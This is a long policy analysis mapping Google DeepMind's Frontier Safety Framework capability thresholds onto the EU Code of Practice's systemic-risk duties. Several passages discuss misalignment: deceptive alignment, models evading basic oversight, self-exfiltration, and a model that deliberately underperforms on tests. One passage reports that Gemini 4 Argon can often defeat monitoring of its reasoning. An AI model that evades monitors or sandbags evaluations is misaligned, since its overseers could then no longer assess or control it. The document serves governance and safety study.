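# How Google DeepMind's critical capability levels map onto the systemic risk duties of the EU Code of Practice

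## Google's framework, the EU Code and how to compare them

The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is Google's protocol for severe risks from its most capable AI models, currently the Gemini family. It sets capability thresholds and describes how Google tests models against them and what must happen before Google releases a model that has reached one. Google published the first version in May 2024, more than a year before the European Union's rules for such models began to apply.

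Those rules now bind Google as well. The company has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI developers can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, covers much the same ground as the FSF. (From here on, "the Code" means that chapter.) The two documents use different vocabularies and have different readers. Google publishes the FSF for everyone, while most of what signatories produce under the Code goes to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office.

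### From the AI Act to the Code

The AI Act puts its strictest model-level duties on a small class of general-purpose AI models, those with systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. In practice, the amount of training compute determines which models qualify. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, a model counts as general-purpose above 10^23 floating-point operations and is presumed to carry systemic risk above 10^25. CSET already classed Gemini 1.5 Pro as a model with systemic risk, so Google's later flagship models presumably qualify too.

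Article 55 of the Act gives providers of these models four duties. They must evaluate their models to identify and mitigate systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The article offers little other guidance and does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable.

Independent experts drafted the Code to fill this gap, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission states that it and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance, and lists Google among the signatories. Meta announced that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, so xAI must show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

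The legal effect of signing the Code is not entirely clear. CSET describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a provider who adheres to the Code complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is more guarded, since its stated objectives include the caveat that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. These descriptions are compatible because a presumption can be rebutted, but the guarded one is safer to work with. Even a perfect match between Google's practice and the Code would therefore not prove that Google complies with Article 55, nor would a mismatch prove a breach, because the Act allows other ways to comply.

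The Code consists of ten Commitments, each with numbered Measures beneath it. In short form, a signatory undertakes to do the following:

1. Safety and Security Framework: write a risk management document (the "Code Framework"), put it into practice, keep it current and give it to the AI Office.
2. Systemic risk identification: work out which systemic risks the model poses and develop scenarios for each.
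3. Systemic risk analysis: gather information, evaluate the model, model and estimate each risk, and keep monitoring after release.
4. Systemic risk acceptance determination: set criteria for acceptable risk and proceed only when the model meets them.
5. Safety mitigations: build safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure.
6. Security mitigations: protect the model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.
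7. Safety and Security Model Reports: report to the AI Office on each model before placing it on the market, and update the report.
8. Systemic risk responsibility allocation: assign clear responsibilities, fund them and promote a healthy risk culture.
9. Serious incident reporting: track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay.
10. Additional documentation and transparency: keep further records for the AI Office and publish summaries where necessary.

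### Enforcement so far

The Article 55 duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for a year the European Commission had no power to enforce them. The Commission explains in a question-and-answer page on the Act that during that year the AI Office received information from providers and held technical discussions with them about compliance. It adds that providers already had to notify the Commission when they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models.

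The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, the Commission can request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. The powers apply to providers wherever they are headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, which includes Google among its examples.

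The Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 29 August, which is probably wrong, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues.

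There is no public sign that Google received one of the requests. The Commission has not published a list of recipients, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, at first named no companies. Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October she told the German press agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests. Google's absence from her answer tells us little, however, because she was speaking about cyberattacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models during test runs. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which describes the Commission's review of the replies, notes that the requests do not imply a breach by anyone.

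Arab 48 also reports a transition period for models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025. A comparison that included Gemini 1.5 Pro would therefore use duties that did not yet fully apply to it. The transition period does not cover Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) or Gemini 4 Argon (autumn 2026), which came later.

### Four versions of the FSF

The FSF has changed a good deal in two years. Version 1.0, of 17 May 2024, had thresholds in four domains, which AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research and development (ML R&D). Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels for its thresholds in version 2.0, on 4 February 2025. Version 3.0 followed on 22 September 2025, two months after the Code. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*,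 describe its main additions as a threshold for harmful manipulation and an extension of safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced ML R&D capabilities. The misalignment thresholds in version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* were exploratory, and Google set no explicit acceptance criteria for them.

In version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, Google added a lower class of thresholds, merged misalignment with ML R&D, raised the recommended security for misuse risks, and wrote a short governance section and a glossary. This appears to be the current version. A July 2026 copy of Google DeepMind's safety page lists nothing later, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that it was still the newest edition on 23 September. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, is also consistent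 with this, because it includes assessments against the kind of threshold that Google introduced in 3.1.

### How the FSF works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out five steps for managing risk, which Google may repeat on different checkpoints of a model before and after release.

Google starts by identifying risks from its models that could be significant or severe, drawing on internal risk taxonomies, its own experts and outside research. It has chosen four domains: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), cyber, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain of ML R&D and misalignment. It has written scenarios and at least one threshold for each domain. This step corresponds roughly to Commitment 2 of the Code.

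Google then assesses inherent risk, meaning how dangerous the model would be with no mitigations in place. It does this mainly through a critical capability assessment, a full test of how close the model is to each threshold, which it conducts before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. The test centres on what Google calls early warning evaluations, which target the specific threat scenarios. Google tries to run them with enough tools and computing power to show what a real system built on the model could do. For later versions of the same model, Google uses a quicker check to decide whether another full test is necessary. The inherent risk assessment corresponds most closely to Commitment 3 of the Code.

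Risk mitigation, the counterpart of Commitments 5 and 6, takes two forms. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy, against theft and tampering. Deployment mitigations, such as safety training, monitoring and account moderation, counter harmful use or misaligned behaviour of the model while Google is running it.

Google then estimates the residual risk, meaning the danger that remains, by testing the mitigations. It runs penetration tests on the security infrastructure and assesses the deployment safeguards through automated evaluations, threat modelling and red teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards.

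The last step is the risk acceptance determination, the FSF's version of Commitment 4. If a model has reached no threshold, it passes without further assessment, because Google reasons that it lacks the capabilities to contribute substantially to the harms. If it has reached one, Google must assess both its security and, in most kinds of deployment, its residual risk. Google concedes that these assessments will often be partly subjective.

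The order of steps in Google's framework differs slightly from the Code's. Under Measure 1.2, a signatory identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds mitigations if they are not. Google puts mitigation before the decision. The difference seems minor to me, except that the Code explicitly requires a signatory to return to the first step after finding the risks unacceptable, while Google's framework includes the repetition in the development of safeguards.

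Four terms recur throughout this report. A critical capability level (CCL), the FSF's main threshold, is a capability level at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A tracked capability level (TCL) is a lower threshold for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google has defined five CCLs and two TCLs. An alert threshold is a point slightly before a CCL that signals a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. A safety case is a reviewable argument that Google has reduced the severe risks linked to a CCL to an acceptable level.

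Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon against both CCLs and TCLs. According to the summary of its findings reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds. Two are CCLs, one for help with high-impact cyberattacks and one for biological information. The third is a TCL for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to understand its own deployment and evade basic oversight.

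The word "unmitigated" places the finding in the inherent risk assessment, but "approaching" is harder to place. An alert threshold should detect when a model is near a CCL. Once a model crosses that threshold, Google must look more closely and draw up a response plan, usually centred on mitigations. A safety case becomes mandatory only when the model reaches the CCL itself. For the stealth TCL, Google never has to produce a safety case, only periodic assessments of the residual risk. Google's duties therefore depend largely on whether a model is near a CCL or at it, and a phrase like "cannot rule out approaching" does not by itself settle which is true.

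### Is the FSF Google's Code Framework?

Under Commitment 1, every signatory must have a Code Framework and confirm it at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. The FSF is the obvious candidate for Google's, but Google does not mention the Code in version 3.1.

The newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (frontierrisk, 2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate compliance framework for the EU rules and for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Google does not appear to have done so. The reviewer, who belongs to a team at the research institute GovAI but writes in a personal capacity, tentatively welcomes this, having argued earlier that separate frameworks were unnecessary. But it is less clear to outsiders which document Google offers to show that it complies with the law, which they at least know for Anthropic and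 OpenAI.

The wording of version 3.1 suggests that Google consulted the Code when drafting it. Google undertakes to review the FSF yearly, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or Google's adherence to it has been "materially undermined", and Measure 1.3 has the same test in almost the same words. Both texts mention mitigations being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" and use the unusual term "model-independent information". The October report on Argon follows the Code even more closely. Its title is close to that of the Code's Safety and Security Model Report, and it has a chapter on "Loss of Control", the Code's name for a risk that Google puts under ML R&D and misalignment in the FSF.

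However, the public FSF lacks some things that a Code Framework must contain. Most clearly, Measure 1.1 requires signatories to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far, and the FSF has no such forecast. A few gaps are unsurprising in a document with other purposes. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, warns that even its sample framework, which is drawn mainly from the Code, may not fully adhere to the Code.

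Judging by the wording and the gaps, most likely either the FSF is the public core of a fuller document or Google sends the AI Office supplements to it. Google could also have written a separate Code Framework and kept it private, and no public evidence rules that out.

### What the public record can show

This uncertainty limits any comparison. The FSF sets out what Google intends to do, while its model reports are evidence of what it did for one model at one time. The reports sometimes go beyond the FSF. In the FSF, Google limits outside involvement to where it is appropriate, but the Argon report has sections on independent external safety testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation. Someone who read only the FSF would underestimate Google's use of outside testing.

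Under Measure 1.4, a signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to its Code Framework, and to every update, within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office also receives Model Reports, redacted only where national security laws require it, and can ask for further records. The Code provides for published summaries only if and insofar as they are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. An omission from the FSF therefore does not prove a breach, because Google may have dealt with the matter in a document that only the AI Office has, or in one of the other safety practices that the FSF complements.

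The comparison gives each Measure one of three findings. "Covered" means that Google's public documents meet the Measure, "partly covered" means that they meet some of it, and "not visible" means that they do not show whether Google meets it. The missing forecast is "not visible" because Google may well have given the AI Office a timeline, but the public cannot check whether it did.

Signatories to the Code commit to what they "will" do, but in the FSF Google often writes that it "may" do something or does it "as appropriate". Where the FSF makes optional something the Code requires, the FSF alone supports a finding of "partly covered" at most. Only a model report showing that Google actually did it can raise the finding, and only for that model.

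## Which risks each document covers

Commitment 2 of the Code requires signatories to identify the systemic risks they must manage in two ways. Every signatory must treat CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation as systemic risks of its model, whatever its own analysis suggests. It must also search for further risks, though it may find none. Google's four FSF domains match the four specified risks fairly well. It is much harder to tell whether Google searches for further risks.

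### How the Code builds the list

Measure 2.1 of the Code divides the open search into three steps. A signatory first compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. It works from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix adds examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, public mental health, freedom of expression, discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The signatory must also take account of incidents and near misses involving its own or similar models, and of relevant information from the AI Office and its Scientific Panel of Independent Experts.

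The second step is to analyse the candidate risks. Appendix 1.2 treats all three parts of the Act's definition of a systemic risk as essential: high-impact capabilities, market impact and spread at scale. Six further characteristics also count towards finding a risk systemic, including speed, irreversibility and the power of a few actors to cause disproportionate harm. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk. Some are capabilities, such as evading human oversight. Others are propensities, or tendencies of the model, such as discriminatory bias or disregard for the law. The rest are affordances and context, such as the tools a model can use and the number of people who use it. In the last step, the signatory decides which candidates are systemic.

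Measure 2.2 then requires scenarios for every risk on the list, in whatever number and detail is appropriate. These scenarios affect later evaluations, because evaluators must draw out a model's capabilities at least as well as the misuse actors in the scenarios could.

Google has scenarios for all four of its domains, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on threat models for each. Google therefore covers Measure 2.2 for these domains, but the FSF does not describe the scenarios in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether they are appropriate.

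### The four domains against the four specified risks

The table compares Google's domains and thresholds with the Code's specified risks. "Uplift" is the extra help a model gives an attacker. The findings concern only which risks each document covers, not whether the thresholds can be measured.

| Specified systemic risk | FSF domain | FSF thresholds | Finding on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cyber | Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) | Covered |
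| CBRN | CBRN | CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL); CBRN uplift (TCL) | Partly covered |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | Partly covered |
| Loss of control | ML R&D and misalignment | ML R&D acceleration level 1 and automation level 1 (CCLs); stealth and situational awareness (TCL) | Partly covered |

The two documents match most closely on cyber risk. The Code covers the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, either by lowering the barriers for malicious actors or by increasing the damage they can do. Google's cyber domain covers help at any stage of an attack, and the CCL applies to attackers of any skill or budget. However, when a model attacks outside systems that nobody directed it at, no threat actor is misusing it, so Google would have to handle the attack under misalignment. Under the Code, the same attack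 could count as cyber offence, loss of control or both.

The Code defines CBRN risk more broadly than Google DeepMind does, because it includes accidents as well as attacks. Google DeepMind puts CBRN under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. A scientist in a legitimate laboratory who accidentally releases a pathogen after following a model's bad advice is not a threat actor. Some misuse safeguards would still help in this case, since a model that refuses to give dangerous instructions would refuse the scientist too. Others, such as user verification, would probably let the scientist through.

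Google's CBRN thresholds also cover fewer actors than the Code does. They apply to uplift for actors with low to medium resources, who Google expects will gain the most. The Code also counts a significant increase in the harm that any malicious actor could achieve, which would include a well-funded group making a worse weapon. A model able to help such a group could probably help weaker ones too, and so would already have reached the CCL. Google's narrower wording is therefore more likely to affect which safeguards it designs than whether it notices the risk.

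Harmful manipulation is harder to compare because the Code's text is ambiguous. It describes risks from "enabling" the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. "Enabling" suggests that a person uses the model to manipulate others. But the glossary defines deception, one of the methods listed, as a kind of model behaviour, and Appendix 1.3 lists a model's tendency to manipulate or deceive as a source of systemic risk. On that broader reading, the risk could include a chatbot that systematically misled its users without anyone directing it to.

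Google limits its manipulation domain to misuse, although the CCL covers any model that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, regardless of who directs it. An evaluation might therefore detect this ability in a model that manipulates people unprompted, but the resulting safeguards would target threat actors.

Google also calls this CCL exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, but the level still has a recommended security standard and goes through the same acceptance process as Google's other misuse CCLs. In the Argon report, the assessment against this CCL takes up about eleven pages, compared with about seven for the CBRN and cyber CCLs combined. Page counts are weak evidence of rigour, but they do show that Google ran a substantial assessment.

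Of the risks in the Code, loss of control matches Google's thresholds least closely. The Code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists ways this might happen, some of which match Google's thresholds well. The TCL for stealth and situational awareness corresponds to self-reasoning and to deception, which in the Code's glossary includes evading oversight. The two ML R&D CCLs correspond to self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI systems. A model reaches the first when its use has accelerated AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

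Self-replication has no threshold of its own. Version 1.0 of the FSF had a separate autonomy domain, but it was gone by version 3.0. Google notes that its security mitigations also protect against a model copying its own weights out of Google's systems (self-exfiltration), but this is a safeguard, not a capability level that would trigger an assessment.

Power-seeking and resistance to goal modification are missing from the thresholds for a different reason. They are propensities, and Google's thresholds measure capabilities. Google considers propensities later, when it estimates the residual risk of a model that has reached a threshold. This order is defensible because operators can still correct a model that tends to resist correction but cannot get round basic oversight. However, it depends on accurate capability tests. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms could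 appear to be below the threshold, and thezvi reports that Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than its predecessors. Google evidently takes the problem seriously, since the CBRN chapter of the Argon report has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

### From exploratory misalignment to a combined domain

Google DeepMind acknowledged in February 2025 that the first FSF had focused mainly on misuse. Version 2.0 addressed misalignment by adding an approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) summarises this part as strategies for detection and monitoring.

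In version 3.0, Google DeepMind set out two misalignment CCLs. At Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further mitigations, Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At Level 2, Google could not rule this out even if it monitored the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning. Both levels were "illustrative only". Google recommended no security level for them and, in a footnote, left misalignment out of the official risk domains.

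The Code had made loss of control a mandatory risk two months before Google's announcement. In the announcement, Flynn and colleagues came close to the Code's definition, writing that misaligned models might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" their operations. The Code uses the same three verbs. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, its only firm thresholds for anything resembling loss of control were those for ML R&D. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* still described the approach to misalignment as exploratory.

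Version 3.1 merged the two subjects and kept Level 1 almost word for word as the stealth and situational awareness TCL. The level now has consequences, including conditions for accepting the risk and periodic assessments that cover high-risk internal use. But Google also moved it down a class, from a provisional marker of severe harm to a firm marker of harm that is significant but not severe.

Level 2 was removed without a direct replacement. Severe misalignment is now covered through the ML R&D CCLs, on the reasoning that a model able to speed up or automate AI research would make misalignment, misuse and structural risks worse. That is plausible, but a model could become good at escaping its monitors before it can do the work of a research team. Under version 3.1, it would then reach no CCL and need no safety case. thezvi's account of the Argon report gives this concern some support. He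 reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has an incentive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. This does not put Argon at the old Level 2, but it is the kind of evidence Level 2 was meant to address.

The severity label is also questionable, because it is not obvious why the harm would be less than severe if a model significantly undermined human control. Google DeepMind describes the TCL as a baseline above which misalignment risks "may begin to arise", which concerns the likelihood of harm more than its scale.

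"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, observes that the Code, legislation and company policies all use the term without a shared understanding that policymakers could act on. Its report, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), proposes three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but falls below the level that US agencies use to identify national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Google's TCL could describe the beginning of any of the three. The Code does not grade loss of control either, beyond its general test for a systemic risk.

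For Argon, Google examined more of the Code's loss of control risk than the FSF required. Besides testing the model against the thresholds, it assessed loss of control risks holistically, assessed the model's alignment propensities and reviewed how far AI has automated research inside Google DeepMind. According to the headings in the Argon report, the review found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components are becoming automated. The FSF's rating remains "partly covered" because version 3.1 does not commit Google to repeating the holistic assessment for the next model.

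### The open search

Google DeepMind describes its search for other risks in a few sentences. It considers "a wide range of risks" in its continuing research and looks at its models' capabilities, propensities and affordances, which are also the main headings of the Code's Appendix 1.3. Based on "early research", it has concluded that significant or severe risks are most likely to arise in its four domains, and it says it will keep looking for others.

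This broadly resembles the Code's process, but the FSF does not list the candidate risks Google considered or its reasons for rejecting any. It never mentions fundamental rights. The closest it comes to a society-wide risk is in the ML R&D domain, where Google worries that AI could advance faster than society can manage. Google also chose its domains for future models in general, while the Code requires companies to identify the risks that stem from the particular model. The Gemini 3 Pro report refers to a "structured risk assessment process" that included identifying risks. But it followed version 3.0 of the FSF, in which identification meant the existing domains plus continuing research, so the phrase is weak evidence that Google searched afresh for risks from that model.

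The FSF leaves other risks to Google's wider safety practices and its AI Principles, and there is public evidence that these practices include real testing. According to thezvi's summary, the Argon report has results on child sexual abuse material, responses about physical and mental health, and hallucination, which fell by more than two thirds compared with an earlier model. Several of these subjects are among the Code's examples. However, a lower hallucination rate shows that a model has improved, not that anyone considered whether false information from a model with Google's reach could be a systemic risk, which is the question in Measure 2.1.

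Google could reasonably reply that systemic risk is a narrow category that excludes many harms to fundamental rights. A biased tool for screening job applicants can do serious damage, but far weaker models can be biased too, so the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced ones. Wide use does not make the risk systemic, because all three characteristics in Appendix 1.2 are essential and wide use meets only some of them. A conscientious search might well identify only the four specified risks.

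That would justify a search that finds nothing, but the Code still requires the search. Some of the Code's examples are also hard to dismiss at the outset. Concentration of power and threats to economic security plausibly grow with a model's capabilities, and the Code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks where the science is incomplete. A framework can also define its scope more openly without committing the developer to a long list. METR's sample framework starts from large-scale harm in all five of the Code's areas, including fundamental rights and society at large.

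The finding for the open search is "not visible". The FSF's wording has also moved slightly further from the Act's. In version 3.0, Google undertook to review whether the FSF was appropriate for managing "systemic risk". Version 3.1 changes that phrase to "significant and severe risk".

### Significant impact and severe harm

The Act and the FSF also differ in how serious a risk must be. The Act's definition requires a "significant impact", which can come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on areas such as public health or fundamental rights. The FSF focuses on severe harm. Neither document quantifies its term, and "significant" describes an effect on a market while "severe" describes harm in general. In ordinary usage, though, "significant" is less serious than "severe", so a risk could be systemic under the Act and remain below every CCL.

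Google narrowed this gap with the TCLs, but it wrote them only for CBRN and for stealth and situational awareness. Cyber and harmful manipulation still have only one threshold each, at the severe level.

This leaves a flaw in the FSF's reasoning. Google clears a model that has reached no threshold on the grounds that it cannot contribute much to "significant or severe risk scenarios". For cyber and manipulation, staying below the threshold supports that conclusion only for severe scenarios. A model that helped criminals carry out damaging but less than severe attacks could pass without reaching any FSF threshold, even if the attacks were serious enough to affect the EU market. Google DeepMind says it may add TCLs for more risks as its threat modelling develops, and a cyber TCL would be the obvious first addition.

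## Capability levels as risk tiers

Once a signatory has identified a systemic risk, Measure 4.1 of the Code requires it to use systemic risk tiers to help decide how much of that risk is acceptable. The tiers are a series of levels at which a model becomes more dangerous. They must be measurable and defined in terms of what the model can do, though the signatory may add the model's propensities, estimates of the risk or other suitable metrics. For each risk, there must be at least one tier that the model has not reached.

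Under the European Commission's text, a signatory may use other criteria for a risk that does not suit tiers, unless it is one of the four specified risks. Google therefore needs tiers for all four, even if the science is immature. The FSF's CCLs and TCLs are the obvious candidates.

Other duties depend on the tiers. Under Measure 1.1, the Code Framework must outline the mitigations each tier calls for and estimate when the company's models will exceed the highest tier they have already reached. Nobody can tell when a tier's mitigations are due if the tier can't be measured. Once a model has reached the top tier, the company has no defined point when it must do more.

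### Google's seven levels

The table paraphrases the five CCLs and two TCLs that Google DeepMind defines in version 3.1 and shows how the Code's conditions apply to each. The last column shows whether there is a higher level in the same domain. For the misuse levels, Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI.

| Level | Definition, paraphrased | Defined by capability? | Measurable? | Higher level in the domain? |
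|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift (TCL) | Helps actors with low to medium resources, in Google's reference scenarios, enough to create a material risk of attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm | Yes, with a risk estimate | Partly: no figure for "significant" or "severe" | Yes: CBRN uplift level 1 |
| CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL) | Helps the same actors in the reference scenarios enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Yes, with a risk estimate | Partly: no figure for "severe" | No |
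| Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Yes, with a risk estimate | Partly: no figure for "severe" | No |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions, so that additional expected harm at severe scale is a reasonable result | Yes, with a risk estimate | Partly: no figure for "severe" | No |
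| Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) | Can learn enough about its deployment, and get round basic oversight well enough, that without further mitigations Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control | Yes, with a judgement about what Google can rule out | Partly: no stated standard of proof | Yes: the two ML R&D CCLs |
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 (CCL) | Has helped to speed up AI development, so that AI progress is substantially faster than historical rates | No: defined by a past effect | Partly: no figure for "substantially" | Yes: ML R&D automation level 1 |
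| ML R&D automation level 1 (CCL) | Can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | Yes | Mostly | No |

The FSF partly covers the requirement for tiers. Every specified risk has at least one level, and all but one of the levels refer to something a model can do. The definitions are weaker on measurability, and the levels in three of the four domains stop sooner than was probably intended in the Code.

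### Capabilities and effects

Google's method for setting CCLs is close to what the Code calls for. Google traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. However, the published definitions mostly describe the resulting harm rather than those capabilities. The cyber CCL, for example, refers to "sufficient uplift" but doesn't specify whether that means finding unknown software flaws, writing malware or breaking into a network unaided. Google DeepMind (2025) said it sharpened the version 3.0 definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance, but the definitions still don't state the capabilities behind those threats.

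The misuse levels still meet the Code's condition, because a tier may incorporate risk estimates as long as capabilities are part of it. But expected harm rises with the number of people attempting attacks and falls as defences improve, so the same model could be above the cyber CCL one year and below it the next. Google removes one source of such changes by using a world without generative AI as its baseline, so a model does not drop below the level merely because a competitor already offers the same help.

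ML R&D acceleration level 1 is the exception in the table. A model reaches it only after people have used the model to speed up AI development substantially, so a newly trained model cannot have reached it yet, however capable it is. If Google waited for this level before acting, the acceleration would already have begun. Google should get some warning, though, because it also evaluates ML R&D capabilities and sets an alert threshold below the CCL.

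For most risks, Google must allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities. But it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into ML R&D than it does, so if its researchers have not managed to speed up their work with a model, others probably will not either. This is a good argument for treating Google's progress as evidence about a model's capabilities. It does not explain why Google made the progress itself the threshold.

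The definition is also hard to apply to a single model, as the Code requires. Google expects any acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows, and more computing power or a new research idea could speed up progress at the same time. The definition leaves unclear whether the relevant rate of progress is Google's or the whole field's. Google could fix most of these problems by defining the level as a model's ability to speed up research by a stated factor, and using observed progress as one way to check for it.

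### When harm counts as severe

Four of the seven definitions depend on the word "severe", which the FSF does not quantify. The "reference scenarios" mentioned in the CBRN definitions may quantify it, but Google does not publish them in the FSF.

The GovAI reviewer at frontierrisk criticises this most directly for CBRN, saying that the TCL and the CCL differ only in that one concerns "significant" harm and the other "severe" harm, and that Google does not explain how to tell them apart in practice. The reviewer is right about the main problem, but a smaller difference between the definitions makes it worse. The CCL refers to additional expected harm, which combines the likelihood and severity of an attack, while the TCL refers to a material risk of attacks of a certain size.

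Suppose, for illustration, that "severe scale" meant 1,000 additional expected deaths a year. A model that raised the yearly chance of an attack killing 100,000 people by one percentage point would add 1,000 expected deaths and reach the CCL. A model that raised that chance by a tenth of a percentage point would add 100 and not reach the CCL. Read literally, the TCL would not cover this second model either, because it concerns attacks whose harm is not severe, and killing 100,000 people is plainly severe harm. Yet a model that raised the yearly chance of an attack killing 50 people by ten percentage points might well reach the TCL, even though it would add only five expected deaths. Google surely does not intend this result, but the wording allows it.

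The stealth TCL is vague in a different way. frontierrisk calls its definition notably vague and says it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. Part of the definition describes capabilities, namely learning about the deployment and getting around basic oversight, and the rest depends on what Google "cannot rule out". This sensibly requires Google to treat the model as having reached the level unless it has good evidence otherwise. But two assessors with the same test results could disagree because one demands more certainty than the other.

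Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the card for a model released in February 2026, reports separate tests of stealth and situational awareness under the older misalignment CCLs, the first of which became the present TCL. The model almost always solved three situational awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently. Its results on the other challenges were uneven, so Google concluded that it was below the alert threshold. Google can therefore devise tests for the TCL, but the FSF does not specify which results would count as reaching it.

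ML R&D automation level 1 comes closest to being measurable, because Google can compare a model's work and costs with those of a real team. But "any team" is ambiguous. It could mean at least one team, in which case a model that took over the work of the most routine team would qualify, or it could mean every team, which is a much higher bar.

There is a good case for leaving part of this to judgement. Google DeepMind describes the science of AI risk assessment as still developing and research on severe harmful manipulation as nascent. A numerical threshold is useful only to the extent that the number predicts the harm. In one of the February tests, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro optimised a training script to run in half the time of the human reference solution, but its average across all the challenges stayed below the alert threshold. A tier based on that task alone would have triggered an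 alert but given little evidence of whether the model could replace a research team.

The Code leaves room for tiers defined without numbers. Its recitals recognise that the best methods are still evolving, and Measure 3.4 allows a signatory to express a risk estimate as a qualitative score such as "moderate" or "critical". "Measurable" therefore more plausibly means that competent assessors with the same evidence should usually agree on whether a model has reached a tier, not that every tier must have a number.

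Google's levels would probably fail even this more lenient test in close cases, because assessors would first have to agree on what "severe" means, which is more a choice than a scientific finding. Google could state a range of deaths or economic damage and still leave the probability of reaching it to expert judgement. One of the Code's examples of a risk estimate pairs a probability range with a range of damage in euros.

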